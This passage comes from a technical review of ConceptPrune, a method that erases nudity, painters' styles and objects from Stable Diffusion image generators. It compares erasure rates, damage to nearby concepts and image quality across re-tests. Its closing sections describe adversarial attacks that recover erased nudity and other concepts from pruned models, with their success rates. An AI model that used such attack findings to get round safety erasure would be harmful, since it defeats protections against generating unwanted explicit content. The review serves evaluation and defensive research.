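The unmodified model should have an erasure rate close to zero after such strict screening, but the detector missed the tench in 32% of its images. This is partly because a prompt that produces a recognisable tench 80% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of passing five out of five, so some prompts on the final list passed by luck. The erasure rates for nudity, parachutes and tench therefore overstate how well every method works.

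CeFlune averaged 96.8%. Six of the other fourteen existing methods also erased more than ConceptPrune, including SAeUron, which reached 100% but ruined the images. Each figure for a single concept comes from 200 images, so chance alone could move a rate of 75% by about six points in either direction. The gap between ConceptPrune and RECE is within that range on nudity but larger on churches and Van Gogh.

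ConceptPrune's mean rate was even higher, at 97.8%, in Li and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion 3, but that figure comes from the collapsed model, so it is not evidence of successful erasure.

### Counting nudity

The four teams that measured ConceptPrune on nudity got two quite different results. The share of nudity left is the count after pruning divided by the count before.

| Measured by | Generator | Prompts | Before | After | Share left |
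|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chavhan and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P | 796 images | 47 images | 5.9% |
| Sun, Zhong and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | I2P | 665 body parts | 33 body parts | 5.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | I2P | 743 body parts | 148 body parts | 19.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Screened | 150 images | 29 images | 19.3% |

The results differ more clearly by model version than by anything else in the table. Deng and colleagues used the same prompts as the first two teams, but their result was close to that of Li and colleagues, who used very different prompts. Chavhan and colleagues developed the method on version 1.5, so its setting for nudity, k = 1%, may be too low for version 1.4. This is only a guess, because the teams also used different software and detector settings. Running both versions with the same detector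 would test it.

The detector settings have a large effect on the raw counts. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the I2P prompts, Deng and colleagues counted 743 exposed body parts, Shi and colleagues counted 646, and *PEAK* (2026), a paper on erasure with sparse autoencoders, reports 582. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports only 209. That last paper leaves out armpits, bellies and feet, which make up 381 of Deng and colleagues' 743 detections. It also accepts only NudeNet detections with a confidence score of at least 0.75, while Deng and colleagues and *PEAK* use 0.6.

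The choice of which body parts to count can change which method does better. In Deng and colleagues' full count, ConceptPrune left 148 body parts and UCE left 182. Without armpits, bellies and feet, ConceptPrune left 73 and UCE left 62. Someone who wants to block pornography might care more about the second comparison.

UCE's count of 182 detections is doubtful. Deng and colleagues and Sun, Zhong and colleagues both report it, and their counts match for all eight body parts, from 62 bellies to 4 male genitalia. The two teams used different versions of Stable Diffusion, and their counts for the unmodified model differ, so separate runs would be very unlikely to match this closely. At least one team must have taken its UCE numbers from elsewhere.

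Another result from Sun, Zhong and colleagues points the same way. On I2P, 8.9% of originally nude images remained nude after ConceptPrune, compared with 63.2% after UCE. These percentages fit a total of 315 nude images, with 28 left after ConceptPrune and 199 after UCE. But 199 images with at least one exposed body part each can't contain only the 182 exposed parts counted for UCE, so the two UCE results must come from different runs. ConceptPrune's results are consistent, since 28 images can contain 33 exposed parts.

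Prompt wording probably matters more for UCE than for ConceptPrune, because UCE's projection edit is tied to particular words and many I2P prompts don't mention nudity. On the benchmark *EMMA*, MACE's erasure score for objects was 98.6 when the prompt named the object and 70.5 when a long description implied it. *EMMA* doesn't include ConceptPrune, so there is no matching figure for pruning.

### Recognising a painter

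Li and colleagues found Van Gogh's style in 25.5% of ConceptPrune's images, while Sun, Zhong and colleagues found it in none by their strictest rule. Both teams used the style classifier released with UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack on erased models. They differed in how high the classifier had to rank Van Gogh for an image to count.

| Van Gogh must be in the classifier's | Unmodified model | ConceptPrune | UCE |
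|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 80% | 0% | 2% |
| Top 3 | 88% | 8% | 20% |
| Top 5 | 96% | 18% | 30% |
| Top 10 | 100% | 25.5% | 56.5% |

The first three rows come from Sun, Zhong and colleagues. The last comes from Li and colleagues, who used different prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4. The results still progress smoothly from row to row, so the top-10 rule can explain most of the apparent disagreement.

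Neither a top-1 nor a top-10 rule defines erasure well. Under a top-1 rule, a picture that closely resembles a Van Gogh counts as erased if the classifier scores Gauguin slightly higher. Under a top-10 rule, a generic painting with thick brushstrokes may count as a Van Gogh, which makes the erasure rate look too low. The unmodified model's 100% under the top-10 rule doesn't show which problem is worse, because Li and colleagues had screened the prompts with the same classifier.

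The classifier is also unreliable for other painters. It never ranked Leonardo first for the unmodified model's images and put him in the top five for only 26% of them, so the near-zero results after erasure are little evidence of how well any method works. The Picasso results are more informative. Chavhan and colleagues reported a perfect CLIP-based score of 100 for ConceptPrune on Picasso. On the same 50 prompts, the classifier put Picasso in the top five for 48% of ConceptPrune's images, compared with 100% before erasure. Every image matched its prompt less closely after erasure, as measured by CLIP, but many still had something of Picasso's style.

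The claim that pruning removes styles more thoroughly than projection editing depends on how researchers measure style, and a different measure reverses the order of the two methods. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) introduced a new projection-editing method in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* and tested it against ConceptPrune and UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used CLIP to assign images to labels for five painters, three of whom (Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio) were not in the original test. After erasure, 19.2% of ConceptPrune's images still received the erased painter's label, compared with 14.5% of UCE's. ConceptPrune did better than UCE only on Picasso.

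### Why churches survive

Several teams found the same weakness with objects. After ConceptPrune had erased churches, the classifier still detected them in 6% of Chavhan and colleagues' images, 24% of Li and colleagues' and 24.6% of Zhang and colleagues'. Sun, Zhong and colleagues reported that 13.7% of the original accuracy remained. Results for golf balls were less consistent, with none left in the original test but some in 21.3% of Zhang and colleagues' images.

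The prompts used to build the mask may explain this. For churches, Chavhan and colleagues paired "a church near a house" with "a house", and "a church near a street" with "a street". Images generated from the reference prompts may already contain walls, roofs and windows, so neurons that help draw buildings in general would be active for both prompts in a pair. Some of these neurons would fail the comparison with the reference and keep their weights. The mask would then remove features that distinguish a church from its surroundings but leave many that it shares with other buildings.

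ConceptPrune erased some other classes almost completely. No team found a tench after its erasure, and garbage trucks remained in at most 0.5% of images. Across all ten classes, Zhang and colleagues measured 5.7% accuracy after ConceptPrune and 7.8% after UCE. Both figures are higher than in the original comparison, partly because Zhang and colleagues merged similar categories. If a classifier labels an image "tape player" after the cassette player has been erased, the standard method counts the erasure as successful, but Zhang and colleagues counted it as a failure.

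UCE's results also varied by class and between papers. For the tench, Zhang and colleagues measured 0%, and the figures Chavhan and colleagues copied also include 0%, but Sun, Zhong and colleagues found that 68.3% of the original accuracy remained. One poorly erased class can dominate an average over four or ten classes. In Zhang and colleagues' test, UCE's average came mostly from the golf ball, at 56%.

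### Re-tests by competitors

Both main re-tests, and the measurements by Deng and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, come from teams with competing methods. Each team had a reason to present its own method favourably and could tune it carefully while running the others with default settings. ConceptPrune is sensitive to its settings and to the software version, so a default run may understate what it can do. These problems cast most doubt on the gaps between the re-testers' own methods and ConceptPrune, such as ActErase's 6 body parts against ConceptPrune's 33, or CeFlune's 96.8% against 88.2%.

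The comparison between ConceptPrune and UCE is less exposed to this problem, because the teams behind the two main re-tests developed neither method. Both teams found that ConceptPrune erased more. Zhang and colleagues are a less neutral source, since their method extends the same kind of edit as UCE, but their results for objects also put ConceptPrune slightly ahead. Chavhan and colleagues were not neutral either, since they were comparing their own method, ConceptPrune, with UCE.

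Weaknesses that several teams found with different prompts and detectors are hard to attribute to one team's bias. The clearest example is the incomplete removal of churches. But if all the teams used the published settings, any error in those settings would affect all their results. A higher k might remove more churches, at the risk of more damage to other buildings.

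## What happens to nearby concepts and to image quality?

The damage ConceptPrune does to the rest of the model depends on the kind of concept it erases. Erasing a painter's style often erases other painters' styles too, but hardly changes everyday objects or general image quality. Erasing an object makes other objects harder to recognise and can make ordinary images noticeably worse.

Accuracy on other classes can stay high after erasure even when image quality gets much worse. AdaVD, a training-free method that filters the target concept out of the cross-attention values while the model runs, is an extreme example. Sun, Zhong and colleagues used it to erase four ImageNette classes, one at a time. The other classes kept between 93% and 100% of their original accuracy, but FID on COCO captions worsened from 17 for the unmodified model to between 148 and 220.

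### The original measurements

Chavhan and colleagues erased each ImageNette class separately and checked how often the classifier still recognised the other nine. ConceptPrune averaged 85.9%. The figures they copied from earlier papers were 80.2% for UCE, 77.5% for Forget-Me-Not and 66.9% for ESD.

Their table omits the unmodified model, which makes the 85.9% hard to interpret. In the earlier tests that supplied the copied figures, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 averaged 78.2% on the same measure. The pruned model beats that baseline whichever class they erased, by between 3.5 points (English springer) and 12.4 points (French horn). Setting weights to zero is unlikely to make a model draw the remaining objects better, so Chavhan and colleagues' set-up probably produces higher scores than the earlier one. Deng and colleagues measured 90.3% for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same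 ten classes, which would make 85.9% a loss of about four points. The difference in set-up may also explain the pruned model's lead over UCE.

Chavhan and colleagues also report different results for four of the classes in the main comparison than in the experiment on which layer to prune.

| Erased class | Accuracy on other classes, main comparison | Accuracy on other classes, layer experiment |
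|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| English springer | 80.1% | 93.7% |
| French horn | 88.2% | 74.5% |
| Tench | 85.0% | 90.1% |

The averages are close, at 83.5% and 82.8%, but individual classes differ by up to 14 points in either direction. The main comparison uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the layer experiment may use 1.5, which could explain some of the difference. Because two runs of the same method differ this much, ConceptPrune's 5.7-point lead over the copied UCE figures is weak evidence that it preserves objects better.

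To test the effect on nearby concepts, Chavhan and colleagues erased Van Gogh and measured how well the model's images still matched prompts for four other painters. The table also gives ConceptPrune's CLIP similarity when each of these painters was the erasure target.

| Painter | Van Gogh erased with UCE | Van Gogh erased with ConceptPrune | This painter erased with ConceptPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
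| Monet | 32.4 | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Dalí | 30.3 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Picasso | 28.8 | 29.9 | 25.3 |
| Leonardo | 29.8 | 28.7 | 26.5 |
| Average | 30.3 | 30.2 | 26.3 |

On average, the two methods seem to preserve other painters' styles equally well. But this test also lacks a score for the unmodified model, so both could have lost much of those styles. The measure is poor at separating preserved styles from erased ones, since Dalí scores 31.2 when his style should be preserved and 29.8 when it should be erased. The methods differ most clearly on Monet, where UCE does 1.5 points better. Monet's style is probably the closest of the four to Van Gogh's.

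On COCO captions, erasing a painter with ConceptPrune raised the FID from 14.5 to 16.9 and lowered the CLIP score from 31.3 to 29.9. UCE raised the FID to 15.7 and left the CLIP score unchanged. Chavhan and colleagues write in their appendix that ConceptPrune maintains general image generation better than UCE, but for painters, UCE did better on both measures in their own table. Their claim has more support when the target is a list of objects, where ConceptPrune had a slightly better FID (17.5 against 17.7) but still a worse CLIP score (29.9 against 31.0).

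The researchers acknowledge one case of damage to nearby concepts, in which erasing the English springer also erased related dog breeds. They don't say how many breeds disappeared or how often. The ImageNette results don't show this either, because the English springer is the only dog among the ten classes.

### Other painters disappear with Van Gogh

Li and colleagues tested nearby concepts more directly. They erased Van Gogh from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then asked for paintings by Monet, Picasso, Dalí, Munch and Warhol, using 100 prompts per artist. They judged the paintings with the same classifier and top-10 rule as for Van Gogh. They also asked for an apple, a cup, a sofa, a bicycle and a dog, and used a vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) to check whether the object was there.

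| Method | Van Gogh missing | Other painters missing | Everyday objects missing | CLIP score, other painters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.7% | 31.54 |
| UCE | 43.5% | 12.8% | 1.1% | 31.10 |
| ConceptPrune | 74.5% | 39.2% | 0.9% | 28.44 |
| ESD | 90.0% | 37.0% | 0.7% | 29.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.0% | 27.2% | 0.7% | 29.93 |
| CeFlune | 100.0% | 22.8% | 3.0% | 24.93 |

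In 39.2% of images, ConceptPrune lost the style of a painter it should have preserved, about three times as often as UCE. This loss is more serious than the figure suggests, because the top-10 rule makes it easy for these painters to count as preserved.

UCE's low figure partly reflects a weak edit. Van Gogh's style was still present in more than half of its images, and an edit that changes little also spares other painters. But ESD and AdvUnlearn, a fine-tuning method that trains against attacks, both removed Van Gogh more often than ConceptPrune did and still lost fewer of the other painters. ConceptPrune's remaining advantage over them in this test is that it needs no training.

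CeFlune has the best balance on detection alone, but its CLIP score for the other painters fell by more than six points. The classifier still detects Monet in most of those images, although they match their prompts much less well. Li and colleagues, who developed CeFlune, reported this result against their own method.

After ConceptPrune, the model kept almost all of its ability to generate everyday objects such as apples and sofas, but the images' CLIP score fell from 30.38 to 29.07, so they matched the rest of the prompt slightly less closely.

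### Why the usual scores miss this

Li and colleagues also tested the Van Gogh edit on 200 COCO captions, where the CLIP score rose slightly after pruning, from 25.75 to 26.01. The score did not reflect the loss of other painters in well over a third of images.

COCO captions seldom mention painters, and *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) makes the same point about erased concepts in general. Concepts that share a shape or a typical setting with the target are at greatest risk.

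Several benchmarks now measure this damage. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) introduced EraseBench, which tests how erasure affects concepts outside the target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests combinations of objects and attributes, and reports that erasing "car" can leave "red car" intact, while erasing "red car" can damage "red bus". Pruning could cause the same problem. If a user paired "a red car near a road" with "a road", the mask could include weights that help draw anything red or any vehicle.

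A benchmark also needs a rule for which concepts count as nearby. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) represents each concept by a centroid, a point in a space where similar concepts lie close together. For each target, the researchers compute the distances between all pairs in a pool of candidates. A candidate counts as a neighbour if its distance to the target is below the 25th percentile of these distances, which gives five to seven neighbours per target. This rule is less arbitrary than hand-picking a list of five painters. The researchers measure how much erasing the target degrades its neighbours, and they separately test whether prompts that only hint at the target can bring it back.

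### Erasing an object harms other objects

Sun, Zhong and colleagues found much more damage to objects than Chavhan and colleagues did. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained for the other nine classes. The unmodified model's FID was 17.0.

| Erased object | Accuracy kept by other classes, ConceptPrune | Accuracy kept by other classes, UCE | FID, ConceptPrune | FID, UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
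| Church | 66.1% | 86.4% | 24.6 | 17.3 |
| Tench | 70.3% | 64.4% | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| French horn | 72.8% | 71.3% | 21.2 | 16.9 |
| Garbage truck | 64.7% | 92.6% | 28.3 | 16.5 |

With ConceptPrune, the other classes lost between 27% and 35% of their accuracy. UCE was less consistent, preserving the other classes much better than ConceptPrune when erasing the church or the garbage truck and slightly worse when erasing the other two. UCE's tench result could come from a faulty run, because UCE barely erased the fish in this test and still damaged the other classes.

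A concept can be erased cleanly with less damage to other classes than this. TRCE, a fine-tuning method, kept at least 92% of the other classes' accuracy for all four targets, although it failed to remove the church. STEREO removed every target completely but kept only between 39% and 60%.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Chavhan and colleagues measured an FID of 17.5 after erasing several objects together, whereas Sun, Zhong and colleagues measured 28.3 after erasing the garbage truck alone. The number of denoising steps may partly explain the difference. Sun, Zhong and colleagues report 50 steps in their main text and 30 in their appendix. ConceptPrune builds its mask from the first ten steps, which would cover a third of a 30-step process instead of a fifth of a 50-step one, and in the original experiments, images deteriorated when the mask covered too many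 steps.

Deng and colleagues also found this damage. When they erased five classes at once, the losses among the remaining classes were even heavier than those Sun, Zhong and colleagues found.

ConceptPrune did better on styles and nudity in the re-test by Sun, Zhong and colleagues. The FID stayed close to the unmodified model's 17.0, at 17.0 after erasing Van Gogh, 16.9 after Leonardo, 18.2 after Picasso and 17.5 after nudity. The CLIP score fell by between 0.6 and 1.1 points, whereas UCE hardly changed it. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where the CLIP score on COCO captions rose slightly after ConceptPrune erased nudity or Van Gogh and fell slightly after it erased any of the four objects.

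ConceptPrune reduces image quality most when it erases the garbage truck or the church, and least when it erases the tench. Many COCO photographs show streets, vehicles and buildings, and few show fish, so the weights that ConceptPrune removes for a truck are likely to matter for many COCO captions. ActErase, which also works on the feed-forward layers, has its highest FIDs for the same two objects, 24.8 for the church and 20.2 for the garbage truck, and its lowest for the tench, at 16.6. UCE's FID stays between 16.5 and 17.7 whatever the target, so the pattern seems to come from intervening in the feed-forward layers.

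FID also combines very different faults in one number. Shi and colleagues compared images that earlier erasure methods produced for harmless prompts with the original model's images. They saw distorted shapes, poorer textures and content that had drifted from the prompt. A user might tolerate poorer textures but not a picture of the wrong thing.

### What the reference prompts protect

The selection rule explains most of this pattern. ConceptPrune removes a weight only if its neuron is more active under the target prompts than under the reference prompts. The comparison therefore protects only what the reference prompts describe.

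Suppose three neurons have these activation norms, and all three have weights large enough to make the shortlist:

| What the neuron responds to | "a cat" | "a cat in the style of Van Gogh" | "a cat in the style of Monet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline of the cat | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Visible brushstrokes | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Swirling lines | 1 | 5 | 1 |

ConceptPrune compares the Van Gogh prompt with "a cat". The outline neuron is equally active for both, so it keeps its weights. The brushstroke and swirl neurons are more active for Van Gogh, so ConceptPrune removes their shortlisted weights. Losing the swirls affects only Van Gogh, but losing the brushstrokes hurts Monet even more than Van Gogh. The procedure never runs a prompt that names Monet, so it cannot detect this damage.

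The same reasoning applies to the other kinds of target.

| Target | Reference prompts | Main damage in the re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| A painter's style | Everyday things, such as "a cat" or "a chair" | Other painters |
| An object | Mostly places, such as "a park" or "a road" | Other objects and, for some targets, image quality |
| Nudity | People, such as "a photo of a person" | Little on COCO captions |

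This also makes Li and colleagues' test of everyday objects easy for ConceptPrune. "A dog" is one of the 20 reference prompts for styles, and a cup or a sofa is similar to the bowl and the chair on that list.

The results of Mansi and colleagues fit this explanation too, since they chose their Van Gogh units without reference prompts and damaged unrelated images.

The references don't fully protect everyday images, because neurons often contribute to several concepts and the comparison requires no minimum difference. This probably explains why CLIP scores on ordinary captions dropped slightly in most of the tests.

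One remedy would be to add prompts for other painters to the references and prune a weight only if its neuron is more active for the target than for each of them. In the example, the brushstroke neuron would keep its weights because it is more active for Monet than for the target. This would require another 20 images for each added painter, but no training. The added painters could be the neighbours from *You Can't Have It Both Ways*.

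Keeping neurons that similar styles share weakens the erasure. If the brushstroke neuron is kept, a Van Gogh prompt can still produce a painting with thick brushstrokes, which a lenient classifier might count as a Van Gogh. How much of this is acceptable depends on the purpose. A company answering one illustrator's complaint may want to remove only that person's distinctive features, but one that wants no trace of the style may accept some damage to the styles of similar painters.

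This explanation is an inference from the pattern of damage, and other causes could contribute. One could test it directly by building two masks for Van Gogh at the same settings, one with the usual references and one with Monet prompts added, and counting how many Monet paintings the model can still generate with each.

### The collapse on Stable Diffusion 3

The most severe reported damage was to Stable Diffusion 3, a newer, transformer-based generator. When Li and colleagues applied ConceptPrune to it, the mean CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 25.37 to 15.16. The score was between 14.2 and 15.9 for all six target concepts, including nudity and a fish. SAeUron's unusable images on Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.07 on the same measure, so the pruned model had almost certainly stopped following its prompts.

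Li and colleagues had to write this version of ConceptPrune themselves, because the original code is for other models. They also adapted three other methods to Stable Diffusion 3. SalUn, a fine-tuning method that updates only the most relevant weights, erased the concepts in 92.75% of images and kept the CLIP score at 25.82. UCE raised the erasure rate only slightly, from 31.4% for the unmodified model to 35.1%. ESD erased well, but its CLIP score fell to 21.36 on average and to 14.54 for Van Gogh.

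The problem seems to be the adaptation rather than the idea of pruning. The damage was similar for six very different concepts, which suggests a fault common to all the masks, such as a setting that removes too many weights. The drop also seems too large for a mask that covers a few per cent of some layers. When Li and colleagues set entire linear layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to zero, the CLIP score fell only to 21.5.

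ActErase selects feed-forward activations in Stable Diffusion 3 with a rule similar to ConceptPrune's, and its CLIP score barely changed, from 25.03 to 24.98. Concept-related activity in these layers is therefore separable enough for a small intervention to work. But ActErase replaces activations with typical values, while ConceptPrune removes their contribution altogether, and Stable Diffusion 3 may tolerate replacement much better than removal.

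ConceptPrune's settings also have no obvious equivalent on Stable Diffusion 3, which processes the text and the image in parallel, with separate feed-forward layers for each. Anyone adapting the method has to decide whether to prune both sets of layers, and pruning the text layers would change how the model processes every prompt. The values of k and t̂ come from experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and may not suit the new model.

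A failed adaptation is therefore the more likely explanation, but the result still matters to anyone who wants to use the method on a current generator. Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune on Stable Diffusion 2.0 and SDXL but reported only how much of each painter's style was removed, not FID or scores for other painters. On SDXL-Turbo, *Concept Acupuncturist* found that existing methods, including ConceptPrune, often reduced image quality. Repeating the Stable Diffusion 3 experiment with much smaller values of k would help settle the question. If no value both removes the concept and keeps the CLIP score near 25, the problem is in the method.

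## Does the erasure hold against adversarial prompts?

ConceptPrune blocks most adversarial prompts written in advance, but it often fails against an attacker who can search for inputs that work on the pruned model itself. Chavhan and colleagues found that the pruned model produced 85.2% and 95.6% fewer nude images than the unmodified model on two published lists of adversarial prompts. An attack with access to the pruned model's weights still made it generate nudity in 64.8% of cases.

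### What an attacker can change

Attacks on an erased model differ in which input they change. Some change the words of the prompt, which anyone can type into a website. Others change the text embedding, the vectors that the denoiser receives, which need not correspond to real words. The rest change the starting noise or the starting image, which many generators accept.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the erased model's weights and can measure how the model reacts to each change in the input, while a black-box attacker doesn't have the weights. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) groups attacks similarly and adds those that change the weights.

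The table lists the attacks that researchers have tried on ConceptPrune.

| Attack | Input it changes | Needs the erased model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | Prompt words | No |
| MMA-Diffusion | Prompt words | No |
| P4D | Prompt words | Yes |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Prompt words | Yes |
| Concept Inversion | Text embedding | Yes |
| RECALL | Image | Yes |
| IVO | Starting noise | Yes |

People who use a model through a website normally can't access its weights and may control only the text of the prompt, while anyone who downloads an open model controls all four inputs.

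An attacker can always type the plain prompt, so a competent attack should succeed at least as often as the plain prompt does. An attack that succeeds less often is weak, and its low success rate is poor evidence of a strong defence. In several published results, the attack succeeds less often than the plain prompt.

### Why pruning might resist attacks

Chavhan and colleagues argue that earlier methods are easy to get around because they depend on the prompt's wording, whereas pruning applies regardless of wording. A neuron contributes nothing through a weight that has been set to zero, however strongly the neuron activates.

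Fine-tuning offers no such guarantee. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 for Van Gogh prompts and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 3. Fine-tuning might lower the activation to 1 when the prompt names Van Gogh, which reduces the contribution to 0.5. But the weight is still 0.5, so an unusual prompt that pushes the activation back up to 6 restores the full contribution.

Yang, Cao and Xu (2024), in *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models*, found evidence that adversarial prompts can reactivate neurons suppressed by erasure in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used ESD, the fine-tuning method, to erase nudity, Van Gogh's style and churches in separate models. In each of 22 layers, they selected the five neurons whose activation had dropped most compared with the original model. The activations of these "concept neurons" differed more between ordinary and adversarial prompts than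 those of other neurons did. In their example pictures, the concept neurons show little activation for the ordinary prompt and become active again for the adversarial one.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result because it uses the absolute change in activation. Neurons with large activations tend to change more under any new prompt, and they are also more likely to be among the five with the largest drop.

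The finding supports ConceptPrune only indirectly, because Yang and colleagues use "neuron" for a channel in the U-Net's convolution blocks, which ConceptPrune doesn't prune. An adversarial prompt could also reactivate those channels in a model pruned by ConceptPrune.

The argument from zeroed weights also applies only to the weights in the mask. ConceptPrune builds its mask from a few ordinary prompts, such as "a parachute in a park", so it finds the weights that matter most for those prompts. Most weights in every layer remain, and an adversarial input may produce a parachute through weights that ordinary prompts rely on less.

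### A trained mask

Yang and colleagues decided against zeroing the concept neurons directly, because a neuron may serve several concepts. When they zeroed one neuron per layer in a model fine-tuned with ESD, erasure improved on both ordinary and adversarial prompts, but the FID on COCO captions rose from 14.3 to 17.3.

Their own remedy does need training. It gives every weight a switch with a value between 0 and 1, adjusts the switches by gradient descent on ESD's objective, then rounds each one to on or off. For nudity, this took 250 training steps and removed about 0.0012% of the weights, a hundredth of the share that ConceptPrune removes. The FID was 13.6, slightly better than with ESD alone.

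The gains were largest for nudity. The table shows the share of prompts for which the concept stayed erased.

| Prompts | ESD | ESD with a trained mask | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, ordinary | 80% | 95% | 60% |
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 40% | 86% | 14% |
| Nudity, P4D | 39% | 82% | 13% |
| Four objects, UnlearnDiffAtk | 73% | 81% | 85% |
| Four objects, P4D | 79% | 84% | 84% |

For Van Gogh's style, the masked model withstood 90% of UnlearnDiffAtk's attempts and 86% of P4D's. For objects, the mask helped much less, and in two of the eight comparisons the masked model did worse than ESD alone. UCE, which only edits projections, resisted the attacks on objects about as well as the trained mask did. The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *Pruning for Robust Concept Erasing in Diffusion Models* reports an overall improvement of about 30% for both nudity and style, whereas the first version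 reported nearly 40% for nudity.

Another experiment suggests that some of the benefit doesn't come from finding the right weights. Yang and colleagues removed the smallest 10% of all weights, either before or after running ESD. Both versions resisted attacks better than ESD alone, but less well than the trained mask. A sparser network may be less sensitive to small changes in its input.

### ConceptPrune's own attack results

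Chavhan and colleagues ran two kinds of test for nudity. The first two columns show how much each method reduced the number of nude images generated from published lists of adversarial prompts (higher is better). The last column shows the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk (lower is better).

| Method | Ring-A-Bell list | MMA list | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 67.6% | 63.3% | 93.2% |
| MACE | 56.4% | 57.9% | 89.3% |
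| ESD | 52.8% | 87.3% | 76.1% |
| ConceptPrune | 85.2% | 95.6% | 64.8% |
| AdvUnlearn | 85.8% | 93.7% | 21.1% |
| Selective Amnesia | 84.3% | 94.3% | 11.3% |

ConceptPrune does about as well as the best fine-tuning methods on the published lists of adversarial prompts, but much worse on UnlearnDiffAtk. Chavhan and colleagues point out that the attack's 64.8% success rate against ConceptPrune is lower than its rates against Safe Latent Diffusion (82.4%) and Stable Diffusion 2 (73.8%), both designed to be safer. Beating those models is weak evidence of robustness, since the attack still works on ConceptPrune almost two times out of three.

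The ConceptPrune paper states that, for styles and objects, UnlearnDiffAtk has success rates "close to 0%" against ConceptPrune but succeeds perfectly against methods such as UCE. The paper's table doesn't support either claim.

| Target | ConceptPrune | UCE | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, ranked first | 2.4% | 94.0% | 32.0% | 2.0% |
| Van Gogh, in the top three | 24.4% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 24.6% |
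| Garbage truck | 0.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Tench | 16.1% | 22.0% | 36.0% | 4.0% |
| Church | 21.7% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 6.0% |
| Parachute | 34.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 14.0% |

Against ConceptPrune, the attack's success rate is close to zero only for the garbage truck and the stricter Van Gogh test. The attack recovered one parachute in three and about one church in five. Against UCE, its success rate on objects ranged from 22% to 68%. ConceptPrune still resists the attack clearly better than UCE and ESD, and it matches AdvUnlearn on Van Gogh without any adversarial training.

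The same team also reports that after ConceptPrune erased several objects at once, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in only 6% of cases, compared with 22% for UCE. This looks too good, because the classifier recognised the erased objects in 7% of the pruned model's images without any attack. The attack did no better than plain prompts, so it probably failed for reasons other than the pruning.

Under Concept Inversion, which attacks through text embeddings, the classifier recognised the erased object in 4.5% of ConceptPrune's images on average over four classes, compared with 71.7% for UCE and 74.5% for ESD. For parachutes the figure was 0.0%, although plain prompts had produced parachutes in 7.0% of images and UnlearnDiffAtk in 34.0% of attempts. An attacker who can choose any embedding can choose those of ordinary words, so a competent embedding attack should do at least as well as a plain prompt.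 The search therefore probably went wrong on the pruned model, producing the 0.0%.

Resistance to adversarial words doesn't guarantee resistance to adversarial embeddings. In *BARRIER*'s (2026) nudity tests, AdvUnlearn limited UnlearnDiffAtk to a 3.4% success rate and Ring-A-Bell to zero, but Concept Inversion, an embedding attack, succeeded in 66.3% of cases. STEREO held Concept Inversion to 4.2%. ConceptPrune's only results against embedding attacks come from the paper that introduced it, so its resistance to them is largely unknown.

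### Fresh attacks and replayed prompts

Two re-tests of ConceptPrune against the UnlearnDiffAtk attack seem to contradict each other. Sun, Zhong and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.99% for nudity. Li and colleagues report 61.3%, averaged over six concepts including nudity.

The teams most likely ran different tests under the same name. Running UnlearnDiffAtk afresh means using the pruned model's weights to search for prompts that work on that particular model. Replaying it means feeding the model a fixed list of prompts that were not adapted to the defence, so the test measures how well someone else's prompts transfer.

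Li and colleagues ran the attacks separately against each erased model, starting from 80 prompts per concept, and they classify UnlearnDiffAtk as a method that needs the model's weights. Sun, Zhong and colleagues don't report rerunning the search. They name fixed lists for MMA and Ring-A-Bell, and they define the success rate as the ratio of nude images after erasure to nude images before it. That definition suits a fixed list because researchers can run the same prompts on both models.

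The arithmetic also supports this. *TRCE* (2025) tests the same four attacks, and its UnlearnDiffAtk test consists of the 142 prompts supplied with the attack. A rate of 0.99% is one image in 101, which would fit if the unmodified model produced 101 nude images from those 142 prompts and the pruned model produced one. Chavhan and colleagues' 64.8% is 92 out of 142. If both teams used the same list, one prompt worked when replayed and 92 worked after a fresh search.

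The list may not contain adversarial prompts. Yang and colleagues took their nudity test prompts from UnlearnDiffAtk's evaluation and describe them as I2P prompts with a high nudity score. These are ordinary prompts that the attack starts from. If the 142 prompts are that set, replaying them tests erasure without any attack.

The gap between replayed and fresh results also appears for the other methods, so it is probably not specific to ConceptPrune. The table shows UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate in three studies. The third column averages Chavhan and colleagues' separate results for the six concepts that Li and colleagues tested, with the top-three rule for Van Gogh.

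| Method | Nudity, Sun, Zhong and colleagues | Nudity, Chavhan and colleagues | Six concepts, Chavhan and colleagues | Six concepts, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune | 1.0% | 64.8% | 27% | 61.3% |
| UCE | 50.5% | 93.2% | 61% | 89.5% |
| ESD | 27.2% | 76.1% | 54% | 58.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | not tested | 21.1% | 13% | 25.7% |

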